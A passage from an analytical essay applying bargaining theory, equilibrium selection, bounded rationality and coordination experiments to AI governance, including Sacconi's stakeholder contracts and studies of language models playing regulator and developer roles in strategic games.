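In *Corporate Social Responsibility and Corporate Governance*, the economist Lorenzo Sacconi applies the theory to companies. Stakeholders in his strict sense are people who can't easily take what they have invested in a company elsewhere, such as an employee who has spent years learning its systems. Once they have invested, the people in charge can exploit them.

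Sacconi models this as a trust game. An employee decides whether to join the company, and if the employee joins, a manager decides whether to abuse the employee's trust. Fair treatment gives each of them 2. Suppose abuse gives the manager 3 and the employee −1, and both get 0 if the employee doesn't join. In a single encounter the manager would abuse the employee's trust, so the employee doesn't join.

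If the manager and employee play repeatedly, many outcomes are stable. The employee will put up with abuse as long as it happens no more than two thirds of the time. At that limit, the employee gets nothing on average and the manager gets about 2.67. Sacconi associates this outcome with companies that care only about shareholder value.

He chooses among these equilibria by asking which of them people would accept if they might occupy either role. An outcome passes only if it would still be a possible equilibrium after the two people changed places. In this game the manager never gets less than the employee, so swapping the payoffs of any unequal outcome gives a result the game can't produce. Only equal outcomes pass, and the best of them gives each person a payoff of 2.

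Fair treatment is also the best outcome in this game by Harsanyi's sum, because 2 + 2 is more than 3 − 1. The two approaches differ when the outcome with the largest total is unequal, as under licensing. Sacconi would reject an equal split that wasn't an equilibrium, but among equilibria he puts equality ahead of the total.

In *A Rawlsian View of CSR and the Game Theory of its Implementation*, Sacconi (2010) separates this choice from the question of whether people will later expect each other to follow it. He also argues that people who accept a norm may come to prefer conforming to it, a motive beyond the standard payoffs.

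Managers in different countries hold different views about whom a company serves. Sacconi cites surveys in which 97% of top managers in Japan, 83% in Germany and 77% in France said their company belonged to all its stakeholders. These results suggest that norms less favourable to shareholders can last, but they don't show that an impartial contract produced those norms. Sacconi himself notes that labour law and concentrated ownership can account for much of the difference between Europe and the United States.

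Hardly anyone has applied these models to AI companies in detail. Some scholars have proposed giving employees, users and the public a role in governing such companies, but mainly as an organisational reform. In *AI and the Social Contract*, Chung and Schiff assess AI governance against the theories of Hobbes, Locke, Rousseau, Rawls and Nozick, but they focus on the use of AI in public governance, not on how gains are divided inside a company.

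The earlier game between AI users and developers shows one difficulty with an egalitarian rule. A safe system gives the user 4 and the developer 3.5, while an unsafe one gives the user −2 and the developer 4 if nobody enforces the rules. If they deal with each other repeatedly, the developer would have to supply an unsafe system one time in 13 to equalize their gains, at an average of about 3.54 each. Few people would call that fair. A slightly higher price would divide the gains equally without harming anyone, but the model doesn't include prices. Whether an egalitarian rule gives a fair result depends on which options the model includes and the scale on which it compares the two sides.

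### Fair-minded parties who fail to agree

Suppose the leading power and the rest of the world both sincerely want a fair regime. The leading power judges fairness by the sum and insists on licensing, while the rest of the world uses maximin and insists on pooling. If neither gives way, they reach no agreement, although any of the three regimes would have made both better off.

Stastny and colleagues call this normative disagreement. They focus mainly on AI systems that different companies train separately and then send to negotiate with each other. The problem doesn't arise if the game is symmetric and the parties can toss a coin. In the standards game, for example, a coin toss between the two common standards gives each side 2.5 on average, which satisfies every impartial rule. But the asymmetric game in their paper has one agreement that gives the players 4 and 1, and another that gives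 them 2 each. The first has the larger sum and the second is more equal, so if one player maximises the sum and the other follows the egalitarian rule, both get 0.

Even closely related rules can conflict. In the example, once the leading power's disagreement payoff has risen by 6, the Nash solution selects licensing and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution selects joint oversight. Baumann (2022) notes in *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* that if one party considers the Nash solution fair and another prefers the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, cooperation can fail even if everyone knows everyone's payoffs.

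Stastny and colleagues tested the problem with AI agents. In one game, two agents collected coins on a grid. Some coins could be collected only by both agents together, which produced the highest total payoff but benefited one agent more. The other coins went to a single agent. The experimenters trained some agents to maximise the total payoff and others to trade off the total against inequality, then paired agents that had trained separately. A score of 0 meant cooperation had failed completely, and 1 meant the pair had done as well as possible by at least one of the two standards.

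When both agents used the total, the pair scored 0.82, and when both took inequality into account, it scored 0.95. When their standards differed, the pair scored 0.12 or 0.92 depending on which agent had which role, probably because the agents clashed only if the disadvantaged one tried to make the outcome more equal. Some agents treated attempts to follow a different impartial standard as cheating and punished them.

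In the pairing that had scored 0.12, the score rose to 0.69 or 0.91 when one of the agents was willing to follow either standard. But a flexible agent always ends up following a stubborn partner's standard. In the example, if the rest of the world accepted any impartial rule and the leading power insisted on the sum, the result would be licensing.

Refusing to be flexible also has a drawback. Stastny and colleagues show that if each party plays its part in an equilibrium chosen by its own standard, neither can get more than the lower of the two payoffs that the standards would give it. If one side follows the sum and the other maximin, the leading power can get at most 9 and the rest of the world at most 4, and both would have done better under joint oversight.

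*Cooperative Oracles* develops a proposal by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky for cooperating with parties who have different ideas of fairness while resisting exploitation. Each player has a "fair set" of outcomes in which it doesn't feel exploited. One way to resist exploitation is to accept unfair demands only some of the time. If the rest of the world considers joint oversight fair, it could accept a demand for licensing with 59% probability. The leading power would then expect 11.8 from making the demand, slightly less than the 12 it could have got from joint oversight. This removes its incentive to misrepresent what it considers fair. But if it sincerely considers licensing fair and demands it, the talks still fail 41% of the time.

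Sharing a moral principle may not be enough either. In *Game-Theoretic Models of Moral and Other-Regarding Agents*, Istrate (2021) studies players who choose whatever action would be best if everyone chose it. If two actions are equally good by this test, two players may choose different ones, and both may get the worst result in the game.

Developers could agree on a fairness standard for AI negotiators before deployment, but training alone may not make a system keep to it. *Conditional Graph Diffusion for Negotiation Support* (2026) reviews studies in which language models bargained fairly because of their initial training, with no guarantee that they would continue to. Prompts to maximise reward aggressively were associated with more fairness violations, and third-party enforcement only partly helped. The paper concludes that negotiation systems need a separate mechanism that enforces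 constraints during use. Such a mechanism could enforce a standard, but someone would still have to choose it. *Differentiable Normative Guidance for Nash Bargaining Solution Recovery* (2026), for example, uses the Nash solution and requires that each party get at least as much as its outside option.

### A simulated negotiation over bias

People who work on AI often use "fairness" in another sense, to mean that a system treats different groups of people alike. A system can pass a common statistical test of this, such as giving favourable decisions to the same share of each group, and still leave one party to a negotiation worse off than it would be with no agreement. But people have to bargain over how much difference between groups is acceptable.

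*Bargaining Over Bias*, a 2026 simulation study, observes that system designers almost always make this decision alone. It proposes that stakeholders negotiate a contract setting how large a disparity they will tolerate, how much weight harm receives, and how much accuracy they will give up. The study compares four ways of negotiating these three terms and proposes a hybrid, Median-then-Nash, which uses medians to narrow the scope of the negotiation and then applies Nash bargaining.

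The simulation ran for 150 rounds with 20 artificial stakeholders. Median-then-Nash achieved a social welfare of 4.06, 60% higher than the 2.54 for Nash bargaining alone. It reached agreement in every round, whereas a unanimity rule never did. The study also suggests that outsiders could verify and audit the median stage, which would make it useful for governance.

Social welfare here means the sum of the participating stakeholders' satisfaction with the terms. This is the utilitarian measure, which the Nash solution isn't designed to maximise. In the three-regime example, licensing would beat joint oversight by 24 to 20 on this measure, although the Nash solution ranks joint oversight higher. The result therefore shows that the hybrid did better by one measure of fairness, but it may have done worse by another. A total of 4.06 could also result from all 20 stakeholders being moderately satisfied,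 or from a few being very satisfied and the rest hardly at all.

Medians have a similar weakness. If 11 of 20 stakeholders want a loose limit on disparities, the median limit will be loose, no matter how badly it affects the other nine. The study distinguishes negotiators' satisfaction from the system's effects on different groups once it is in use. A loan applicant whom the system wrongly rejects may never have had a representative in the negotiation. The reported results also don't show whether a company would keep to the agreed terms when breaking them was profitable.

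### Comparing gains, and people with no seat

The sum and maximin both require us to compare one side's gains with the other's. Binmore points out that choosing behind the veil requires this too, because people have no basis for a choice unless they can say whether they would rather be Adam in one situation or Eve in another. Harsanyi showed that, under mild conditions, such judgements amount to an exchange rate between one person's units of utility and another's. The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions don't use an exchange rate, so they can't reflect that the same amount of money may mean far more to a poor country than to a rich one.

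The comparison is especially doubtful when the parties are whole populations, because Harsanyi's reasoning gives everyone an equal chance of being any person, not of being either negotiating party. If the figures in the example are gains per person and the rest of the world has four times as many people as the leading power, the weighted totals are 36 for licensing, 44 for joint oversight and 49 for pooling. Pooling then has the highest utilitarian total, and it is also the maximin choice. This holds whenever the rest of the world has more than about 1.8 times the leading power's population, which is true for any single country, since none has more than about a fifth of the world's people. Much of the apparent conflict between the two measures came from counting each side as one person.

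Some people affected by a regime have no place in the negotiations. Sacconi uses "stakeholders in the broad sense" for people who bear a company's side effects without dealing with it. In his account, the founding contract must either reject plans that harm them or compensate them before anyone divides the profits. These claims take priority, but they only limit what others may do and don't include a share of the profits.

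Treating future people in the same way would change the choice of regime. Suppose that licensing would harm later generations and the other two regimes would not. Sacconi's rule would first exclude licensing, and joint oversight would then have the higher sum (counting each side once), 20 to 19. A utilitarian would instead count the harm in the total, so a large enough gain today could outweigh it. But if there were very many people in later generations, their interests could decide the choice.

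Binmore's theory works less well for future people. In his account, people maintain fairness by rewarding and punishing each other, and those who don't yet exist can do neither. Today's governments could agree on a regime that is fair between them, enforce it perfectly and still pass the risks on to future generations.

*Contesting the public interest in AI governance* recommends public contestation as a safeguard for interests that decision makers overlook. AI companies and regulators would have to let outsiders challenge their decisions and respond to those challenges. This could help people a regime harms today, such as loan applicants rejected by a biased system. Future people would need someone alive now to bring the challenge for them, and that person's interests might differ from theirs.

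## What changes when the players are not fully rational?

Standard game theory assumes that players have stable goals, correctly predict how others will behave and never choose the worse of two options by mistake. When a player is a state or a company, the theory also assumes that thousands of people choose as if they had one mind. No real government meets all these assumptions. Relaxing them one at a time shows which earlier results depend on each.

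### Players who make mistakes

McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, studied players who tend to choose the better option but sometimes choose a worse one, and who make a mistake less often when it would lower their payoff more. In a quantal response equilibrium, each player expects the others to make such mistakes, and these expectations are correct on average.

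The most common version uses the logit formula. If one option is better than the other by g, a player chooses it with probability 1/(1 + exp(−λg)), where λ measures the player's precision. At λ = 0, the player chooses each option half the time. If one option is better by 1, the player chooses it about 73% of the time at λ = 1 and 98% of the time at λ = 4.

Let p be the chance that each country restrains in the example game at c = 3. Restraint is then better than acceleration by 3p − 2, so in equilibrium

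p = 1/(1 + exp(−λ(3p − 2)))

At λ = 1, the only solution is a restraint probability of about 0.20. Suppose each country starts certain that the other will restrain. Restraint is then better by 1, so each restrains 73% of the time. But against a rival that restrains 73% of the time, restraint is better by only 0.19, so each restrains 55% of the time. Repeating the calculation gives 41%, then 32%, and converges to about 20%.

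The table gives the stable solutions at two levels of danger. Where there are two, a third solution between them marks the tipping point.

| Precision λ | Chance of restraint at c = 3 | Chance of restraint at c = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 20% | 94% |
| 2 | 2% | 2% or 99.7% |
| 4 | Below 0.1% or 98% | Below 0.1% or almost 100% |

At c = 3, the solution with restraint exists only if λ is above about 3.1. Noise can therefore remove an equilibrium that would be stable between flawless players and passes Selten's test of very rare mistakes. At c = 5, noise instead removes the race, which disappears when λ is below about 1.4. In both cases, the risk-dominant outcome is the one that persists under more noise. McKelvey and Palfrey also show that, in almost every game, following the solution from λ = 0 as errors shrink to zero selects a single Nash equilibrium. Here, this selects the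 race at c = 3 and restraint at c = 5.

Small changes in precision (λ) can have large effects. *Singularities and Catastrophes in Economics* (2019) discusses games in which equilibria appear or vanish as the noise changes. In the example game at c = 3, a slight fall in λ to below 3.1 would cut the chance of restraint from about 88% to less than 1%. Raising λ again wouldn't restore restraint, because the race is also an equilibrium at the higher precision. A crisis that made governments careless for a few months could therefore do lasting damage.

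Nobody knows what λ would be for a government, and the theory is easy to fit to data after the fact. *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok, 2007) proves that, without further assumptions about the errors, the theory can explain any behaviour in any game of this kind. The logit version rules some behaviour out, but sometimes wrongly. In an experiment reported in *M Equilibrium* (2018), 62% of choices fell in a region that no logit equilibrium can reach.

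The logit formula also depends on how the analyst lists the options. *Equilibrium notions and framing effects* (2010) discusses a coordination game in which one player has a safe alternative that is never part of a Nash equilibrium, and shows that adding a second such alternative can change the logit prediction. In the race, splitting acceleration into a public programme and a private one with identical payoffs also removes the restraint solution at λ = 4, although nothing real has changed. The figures in the table therefore illustrate how mistakes can spread but don't predict how often governments will make them.

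Players may also differ in how carefully they choose. *Heterogeneous Noise and Stable Miscoordination* (2023) finds that a population can remain miscoordinated at much lower noise levels if it mixes careful and careless players than if all are equally careless.

### Wrong beliefs and fear of loss

Players in a quantal response equilibrium make mistakes, but they still predict each other's behaviour correctly on average. Level-k models drop that assumption. A level-1 player thinks the others choose at random, a level-2 player thinks the others are at level 1, and so on. In the example game at c = 3, a level-1 country makes the risk-dominant choice and accelerates. A level-2 country expects this and accelerates too, as does every higher level. At c = 5, every level restrains. Deeper reasoning doesn't help the countries reach the better outcome, because every higher level builds on level 1's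 best response to random play.

People also judge outcomes against what they are used to. In Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's prospect theory, losses relative to a reference point count for more than equal gains. Waldner, Kungurtsev and Ashimosi (2026), in *Noncooperative Human AI Agent Dynamics*, use the theory to model people who play against AI systems that simply maximise expected payoffs. They typically weight losses 2.25 times as heavily as equal gains.

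With that weight, the starting point matters in the example game at c = 3. Two countries that are already racing are used to a payoff of 4. If one restrained alone, it would get 2, and this loss of 2 would count as 4.5. Ignoring prospect theory's other adjustments, each country would need to be 82% confident that its rival will restrain before doing so itself, instead of 67%. Two countries that are already restraining are used to 7. Every other outcome is a loss for them, so the extra weight affects both options equally and the threshold stays at 67%. Loss aversion therefore makes it harder to stop racing but doesn't help to sustain restraint.

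This effect depends on the reference point. Waldner and colleagues note that if players compare results with what they expect in equilibrium, only the equilibria in which at least one player randomises differ from those in the standard theory.

### Learning over the long run

Players who can't work out an equilibrium may still learn one through trial and error. Kandori, Mailath and Rob (1993), in *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games*, studied a population whose members move towards whatever has been more successful but occasionally choose at random. H. Peyton Young published a similar analysis in the same year. Both analyses identify the outcomes that remain common as the probability of a random choice approaches zero. These outcomes are called stochastically stable.

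Suppose 30 companies play the example game at c = 3 against one another in every period. Each responds to what the others did in the previous period, restraining only if more than two thirds of them did. Moving the group from full restraint to a race takes 10 mistaken accelerations in the same period, while moving it from a universal race back to restraint takes 21 mistaken restraints. As mistakes become rarer, 21 at once become far less likely than 10, so the group spends nearly all its time racing.

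In symmetric two-by-two games, this reasoning favours the risk-dominant equilibrium. The risk-dominant strategy is the best reply when the other players are evenly split between the two strategies, so more than half of a large population must switch by mistake before the rest abandon it.

The stochastically stable outcome can take a very long time to arrive. If each company errs 5% of the time, 10 or more of the 30 will err together in about one period in 860,000. With monthly decisions, restraint would last more than 70,000 years on average, even though it isn't the stochastically stable outcome, and a race would last far longer. Over any period that matters for AI, the group would probably stay wherever it started. Glenn Ellison showed in 1993 that change can come much sooner if players respond only to a few neighbours, but the leading AI companies all watch each other.

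If there are only two countries and each responds to the other's last move, a single mistake can upset either equilibrium, so the number of mistakes needed to leave each one no longer favours the race. Longer memories partly restore the race's advantage. A country that responds to its rival's last nine choices would leave restraint after four mistaken accelerations but would need seven mistaken restraints to leave the race. However, a race that ends when AGI arrives may not last long enough for that many mistakes to happen in either direction.

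The prediction also requires mistakes to be about equally likely in every situation. Bergin and Lipman (1996), in *Evolution with State-Dependent Mutations*, prove that if error rates can differ between situations, suitable rates can select any of the long-run outcomes possible without mistakes. They argue that people who already earn the highest possible payoff have little reason to experiment. In the example game, restraint would become the long-run outcome if the error rate under restraint were below about the square of the rate during a race, for instance below one in 10,000 if the rate during a race were one in 100.

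It isn't clear that AI companies would err in this pattern. Bergin and Lipman also mention an older argument that mistakes that cause larger losses should be rarer. A company that wrongly accelerates during mutual restraint loses 1, while one that wrongly restrains during a race loses 2, so on that view mistakes would be more common under restraint. Bergin and Lipman conclude that a theory of this kind needs to explain why mistakes happen.

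Attitudes to risk can also reverse the result. *Entropic Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning and Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games* (2026) shows that in games like this one, the payoff-dominant equilibrium is stochastically stable if the players tolerate enough risk. Otherwise, the stable equilibrium is the one whose strategy has the higher worst-case payoff. In the example game, the worst payoff is 4 for accelerating and 2 for restraining, so a cautious population ends up racing.

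### Players who care about norms or about each other

The example game assumes that each country cares only about its own position and safety. In Sacconi and Gianluca Grimalda's model of conformist preferences, players who have agreed on a norm gain from following it, beyond their material payoff, but only to the extent that they expect others to follow it too.

In the example game, suppose the norm is restraint and a country gains k from keeping to it when its rival does the same. At c = 1, mutual restraint is worth 7 + k and accelerating while the rival restrains is worth 8, so mutual restraint is stable if k is greater than 1. The game then changes from a prisoner's dilemma to a stag hunt, because mutual acceleration also remains stable when a country gains nothing from following a norm that its rival ignores. In general, a country should restrain if it is at least d/(c + k) confident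 that its rival will restrain, so the norm has the same effect on the choice as a greater shared danger. At c = 3, a k of 2 lowers the required confidence from 67% to 40%.

Huang, Tharas and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough*, consider agents that care about everyone's payoffs, whether or not the others do. Each maximises its own payoff plus w times the total payoff of all players, including itself. Their argument for such agents starts from the limits of contracts. If two companies' AI agents write software together, a contract can stop either from dropping out, but it can't require high effort if nobody can measure effort. An AI treaty would face a similar problem if inspectors could count chips but couldn't tell how carefully a laboratory ran its tests.

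Huang and colleagues prove that under such conditions no set of penalties and rewards can bring self-interested agents to the best total result, while agents that care enough about the total can reach it. The proof assumes much of its conclusion, because its central condition is that in some situations the contract can't distinguish, no efficient outcome is an equilibrium for self-interested players, whatever the rules. The theorem is therefore most useful for describing when contracts fail, and we need evidence to learn how often they do.

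Caring about the total makes restraint easier in the example game but doesn't remove the race. At c = 1, mutual restraint becomes stable once w exceeds 0.5. At c = 3, a w of 0.5 lowers the required confidence from 67% to 33%. But when one country is already accelerating, the total is 8 whether the other accelerates (4 + 4) or restrains (6 + 2). By restraining, the second country would lose 2 and its rival would gain 2, with no reduction in danger, so neither country gains by stopping alone, however much it cares about the other.

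The theorem avoids this problem because Huang and colleagues assume that an individual's cooperation always raises the total. That assumption is false in RAND's race, but it would be true if a second accelerating country added to the danger. If the harm to each country at c = 3 rose by a quarter when both accelerated, a country with a w above about 0.83 would stop accelerating even if its rival didn't, and the race would no longer be an equilibrium.

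### States and companies as groups

The race game represents each country by a single set of payoffs. The political scientist Graham Allison challenged this way of explaining foreign policy in *Essence of Decision* (1971), a study of the Cuban missile crisis. He argued that many government actions result from organisational routines and bargaining among officials, not from a single calculation of the national interest.

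The person who decides may face different payoffs from the country. Suppose that at c = 3, a president gains an extra 1.5 from accelerating, because it brings jobs to important districts or pleases donors. If the rival restrains, the president gets 7.5 from accelerating and 7 from restraining. The president then faces a prisoner's dilemma even though the country faces a stag hunt, so evidence that mutual restraint is better for the country won't change the president's decision.

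Domestic politics can support restraint too. Fearon argued in 1994 that leaders who back down from public commitments may lose support at home, a loss he called an audience cost. At c = 1, a country gains 1 by breaking mutual restraint, so a leader will keep a treaty if voters would punish a breach by more than 1. But this works only if voters care about the treaty and can see the breach, and some may reward a leader for winning the race.

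Elections also affect how much a rival can rely on a promise. At c = 2.5, restraint requires 80% confidence. If a party opposed to the agreement has a one-in-four chance of taking power in the other country, confidence can't exceed 75%, however sincere the present government is. In 1988, Robert Putnam described international negotiation as a two-level game, in which a government must reach a deal that both its foreign counterpart and its supporters at home will accept. Domestic opposition can make a deal impossible, but it can also strengthen a negotiator who can truthfully say that parliament would reject anything less.

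A company may have no stable ranking of its options. Suppose three equally strong groups must choose whether to release a model now, test it for another month or cancel the release.

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety staff | Cancel | Test | Release |
| Engineers | Test | Release | Cancel |
| Sales staff | Release | Cancel | Test |

The sales staff rank testing last because they think the company would lose its lead during the delay and still have to pay for a launch. Two of the three groups prefer cancelling to testing, two prefer testing to releasing, and two prefer releasing to cancelling. No payoff function can represent these circular majority preferences, and the decision may depend on who sets the agenda.

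Formal authority may not settle such disputes either. OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. Most of the staff then threatened to leave, and he returned within days of his dismissal. A rival that had studied only the board's powers and aims would have poorly predicted what the company did.

Treating an actor as one player is most reasonable when its decision-makers want roughly the same thing, or when one of them can impose a decision. Otherwise, it may be better to model its factions as separate players. This usually adds equilibria, since each faction's choice depends on what it expects the others to do.

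### Coordination experiments with people

Laboratory experiments show what people do when several equilibria are available and one is better for everybody. The best-known early study is by John Van Huyck, Raymond Battalio and Richard Beil, who published it in 1990. Groups of 14 to 16 people each chose a level of effort from 1 to 7, without talking. Each person's pay for the round was

$0.60 + $0.20 × (lowest effort in the group) − $0.10 × (own effort)

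Any common level of effort is an equilibrium. If everyone chooses 7, each earns $1.30, and if everyone chooses 1, each earns $0.70. But a person who chooses 7 when someone else chooses 1 earns only $0.10.

In the first round, about a third of the participants chose 7 and only 2% chose 1. People then saw the lowest choice in their group and lowered their own. Within a few rounds the minimum in every group was 1, and by the tenth round 72% of participants chose it. When the experimenters removed the cost of effort, nearly everyone went to 7.

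Group size made a large difference. When two people played together repeatedly, most pairs soon reached an effort of 7. Raising one's effort by one step gains $0.10 if everyone else matches it and loses $0.10 otherwise, so it is worth doing only if there is at least an even chance that all the others will match it. A player in a pair therefore needs to be at least 50% sure of one person, while a player in a group of 15 who choose independently needs to be at least about 95% sure of each of the other 14.

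The number of players and the cost of effort don't change the set of Nash equilibria in this game, so Nash equilibrium alone can't explain their effects on behavior. Anderson, Goeree and Holt (2001), in *Minimum-effort coordination games*, added logit errors to the game and found a single equilibrium, in which effort falls as the group grows or the cost of effort rises. As the errors shrink, this equilibrium approaches an outcome similar to the risk-dominant one in two-by-two games. The experiments therefore support risk dominance more than payoff dominance, at least for large groups of strangers.

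It is uncertain how far this applies to AI powers. The participants played for about a dollar a round and couldn't communicate, while governments have diplomats, analysts and decades of experience with each other. Two powers that deal with each other repeatedly resemble the fixed pairs, which did well. But the pairs had an easier task than countries at c = 3, because effort required only 50% confidence and restraint requires 67%. The collapse of the larger groups is a warning for agreements that any one of many developers could ruin.

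### Language models in the roles of regulators and companies

Researchers can't run experiments on governments, so some have asked language models to play the part of governments instead. Buscemi and colleagues gave the roles of user, developer and regulator to copies of one model, either GPT-4o or Mistral Large. The models received payoffs like those in the earlier game between these groups and chose without communicating, either once or over ten rounds. Enforcement reduced the regulator's payoff by 0.5 or 5, and an unsafe system was either slightly harmful or slightly useful to users.

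GPT-4o and Mistral Large often behaved in opposite ways. In single games, GPT-4o users mostly refused AI when trust was unconditional, but trust and compliance rose when users could make their trust depend on the regulator's reputation. With Mistral Large, conditional trust led users not to adopt AI and developers to build it unsafely, even when enforcement was cheap and the evolutionary model predicted cooperation. Over ten rounds, GPT-4o developers and regulators started out cooperating and then cooperated less, while cooperation among the Mistral agents dipped and recovered.

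Buscemi and colleagues hypothesize that the models combine the payoffs with what their training data contain about distrust of institutions. They also tried giving the agents personalities, such as a strict regulator or a risk-averse user. With conditional trust and cheap enforcement, most combinations of personalities still ended in distrust and neglect.

Balabanova and colleagues added a commentator as a fourth role and used the same two models in single games. Commentators usually investigated when the gain to their reputation was large enough. Developers complied often when commentators investigated them, and less often when commentators investigated regulators. Regulators mostly neglected enforcement, which matched the theory when commentators investigated developers.

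The prompt in that study limits what its results can show about regulators. Each model received a brief description of the four roles, the payoffs for all 16 combinations of choices, and an instruction to maximise its rewards. The prompt labelled the choices Option A and Option B to avoid loaded words such as "trust", so a model had to infer from the payoffs which option meant enforcement. In the sample prompt, Option A was the cooperative choice for every role, so a model that habitually picked the first option would have appeared to cooperate.

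Other tests suggest that models have this habit. *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,535 scenarios built from a database of AI risks, covering six types of game. In one, a defence minister and a rival each choose whether to accept limits on autonomous weapons or accelerate their deployment. Randomly ordering the options in simple coordination games lowered success by 10.5 percentage points on average.

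Cobben and colleagues tested 15 models, each playing against itself. The models chose the actions that gave the highest total payoff 61% of the time, but this rate varied widely between models. The table shows six of them.

| Model | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt | All six games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Opus (Anthropic) | 98% | 70% | 87% |
| Llama 3.3 70B (Meta) | 84% | 84% | 81% |
| GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | 59% | 31% | 63% |
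| Gemini 3 Flash (Google) | 18% | 85% | 63% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 (DeepSeek) | 8% | 26% | 46% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast (xAI) | 2% | 20% | 35% |
| Average of all 15 | 47% | 57% | 61% |

Gemini 3 Flash played close to the theoretical optimum for a trusting but self-interested player, defecting in the prisoner's dilemma and cooperating in the stag hunt. Claude 4.5 Opus partly did the reverse, cooperating more reliably in the prisoner's dilemma, where defection scores higher, than in the stag hunt. More capable models didn't consistently score higher overall.

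The models also behaved differently depending on whether the same strategic problem looked like a policy decision or an exercise in game theory. Adding explicit payoffs to the stories in the prisoner's dilemma and in chicken, a game where the worst result comes when neither side gives way, lowered the share of choices that were best for the group by 10.6 percentage points. When the models saw the prisoner's dilemma as payoffs without a story, they chose the Nash equilibrium 91% of the time.

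Cobben and colleagues also tried five changes to the rules on six models. A trusted mediator who recommended actions raised the share of socially best choices by 31 percentage points, from 62%, while contracts raised it by only 3. In the game of chicken, the share of mutual crashes rose from 6% to 38% with contracts and to 26% with messages. Models often pressed on when told that the other side would give way.

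Instructions about goals had even larger effects. Huang and colleagues ran prisoner's dilemmas and stag hunts with five models, in versions where each player could secretly choose low effort. The table shows how often the models reached the highest total payoff.

| Instructions | Prisoner's dilemma, no contract | Prisoner's dilemma, enforced contract | Stag hunt, no contract | Stag hunt, enforced contract |
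|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise your own payoff | 0% | 39% | 15% | 32% |
| No instruction about goals | 9% | 87% | 28% | 82% |
| Maximise the group's total | 99.5% | 99.9% | 100% | 98% |

These results agree with the theorem, but they mostly show that models do what the prompt asks. Huang and colleagues tested the models' default behavior in simpler games with no instruction about goals, using the quantal response model to separate concern for others from noise. Estimated concern for others was clearly positive for GPT-4o and at or near zero for the other four models. Huang and colleagues also warn that one selfish agent can exploit a group of prosocial ones.

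Self-play results are also hard to apply to states. *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents* analysed more than 200,000 decisions by seven models. Models that cooperated with copies of themselves did so because they expected the other player to choose as they did, not because they recognised a copy. They cooperated just as much with a stranger whose choices they expected to match theirs. Washington and Beijing have much less reason to expect their choices to match. When Cobben and colleagues paired different models, performance fell by 6 points on average, and most of the loss fell on the most cooperative models.

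None of these studies compares the models' choices with decisions that real regulators or companies made in similar situations. The simulated regulator has no budget or career to protect and no minister to answer to. Buscemi and colleagues also acknowledge that one agent stands for the average behaviour of a whole group. If changing the model or one sentence of the prompt reverses the outcome, the simulation gives little basis for predicting what a real regulator will do. Simulations can still help researchers find gaps in a proposed rule, as when contracts banned open defection and selfish agents secretly put in low effort instead.

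The studies are more informative about the AI systems themselves, which matters if governments and companies use them to advise or negotiate. Two ministries that relied on Claude 4.5 Opus would probably get different advice about a prisoner's dilemma than two that relied on Grok 4.1 Fast. A ministry would then need to know which system its rival used, what instructions that system had, and whether officials would follow its advice. Developers replace their models often, so a ministry that had learned to predict its rival's system might have to start again after the next update.

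## How can actors move from a worse regime to a better one?

In the example game at c = 3, two AI powers that race get 4 each, although they would get 7 each if both showed restraint. Neither can gain by stopping alone, because a power that stops while the other keeps racing gets only 2. Both have to stop at about the same time, and each will do so only if it is at least two thirds sure that the other will too. The race can therefore end without any change in payoffs if both sides come to expect restraint from each other.

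### Focal points

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Thomas Schelling studied how people coordinate when they can't talk to each other. He asked students when and where they would try to meet a stranger in New York. The most common answer was noon at the information booth in Grand Central Terminal. A library would have done just as well, but the students expected other people to think of the station. In another question, two people each wrote down a claim to part of $100 and received it only if the two claims totaled no more than $100. Of 40 people, 36 claimed $50, although a split of $70 and $30 is an equilibrium too.

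Schelling called outcomes that stand out focal points. Focal points may not help the two powers move from racing to restraint, because an outcome can stand out for many reasons, including habit. Mutual restraint stands out because it is better for both powers, but so does mutual acceleration, because they are already doing it.

Rules are easier to converge on when they stand out from the alternatives. Schelling argued that a ban on using nuclear weapons is a more natural limit in war than a ceiling on their size, because "none" is unlike any other quantity, while any ceiling is much like a slightly higher one. A complete halt to training new AI models would have the same advantage. An agreement to slow training would have to specify a number, and each side could propose one that suits it.

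Focal points are also much less effective when interests diverge. Vincent Crawford, Uri Gneezy and Yuval Rottenstreich reported in 2008 that most pairs of people coordinated on the more prominent of two options when both options paid them equally. Far fewer pairs succeeded when one option paid slightly more to one person and the other option paid slightly more to their partner. In the standards game, where each side prefers its own rules, a well-known standard may therefore fail to attract the side that would do better under a different one.

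### Promises and costly gestures

Game theorists use the term "cheap talk" for messages that bind nobody and have no direct effect on payoffs. In 1996, Joseph Farrell and Matthew Rabin set out two tests that help show when cheap talk should convince a listener. A promise is self-committing if the speaker would want to keep it once the listener believed it. It is self-signalling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it only when the speaker intends to keep it.

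| Statement | Self-committing? | Self-signalling? |
|---|---|---|
| "We will restrain", at c = 3 | Yes: keeping it gives 7 and breaking it 6 | No: a country that plans to accelerate gets 6 if the rival believes it and 4 if not |
| "We will restrain", at c = 1 | No: breaking it gives 8 and keeping it 7 | No: a country that plans to accelerate gets 8 if the rival believes it and 6 if not |
| "We will use our own rules", in the standards game | Yes: keeping it gives 3 and breaking it 1 | Yes: a side that planned to use the other's rules would get 1 if believed |

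Talk works best in the standards game, as long as only one side speaks. Aumann's objection applies to the game in the first row, where a country may urge restraint whatever it plans to do, so others learn nothing about its plans from what it says. People seem to trust each other more than this argument implies. Gary Charness tested it in an experiment published in 2000, using a game with the same structure. He found that a message usually led both players to the better equilibrium if the sender spoke before choosing, but messages were less effective when the sender had already chosen.

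Anthropic's rivals quickly endorsed Amodei's call for a slowdown in September 2026. In November, however, the nonprofit evaluator METR found that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as quickly as a year earlier, as ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports. This is weak evidence of hypocrisy, because a company that would sincerely slow down if its rivals did would also keep going until they agreed to slow down too.

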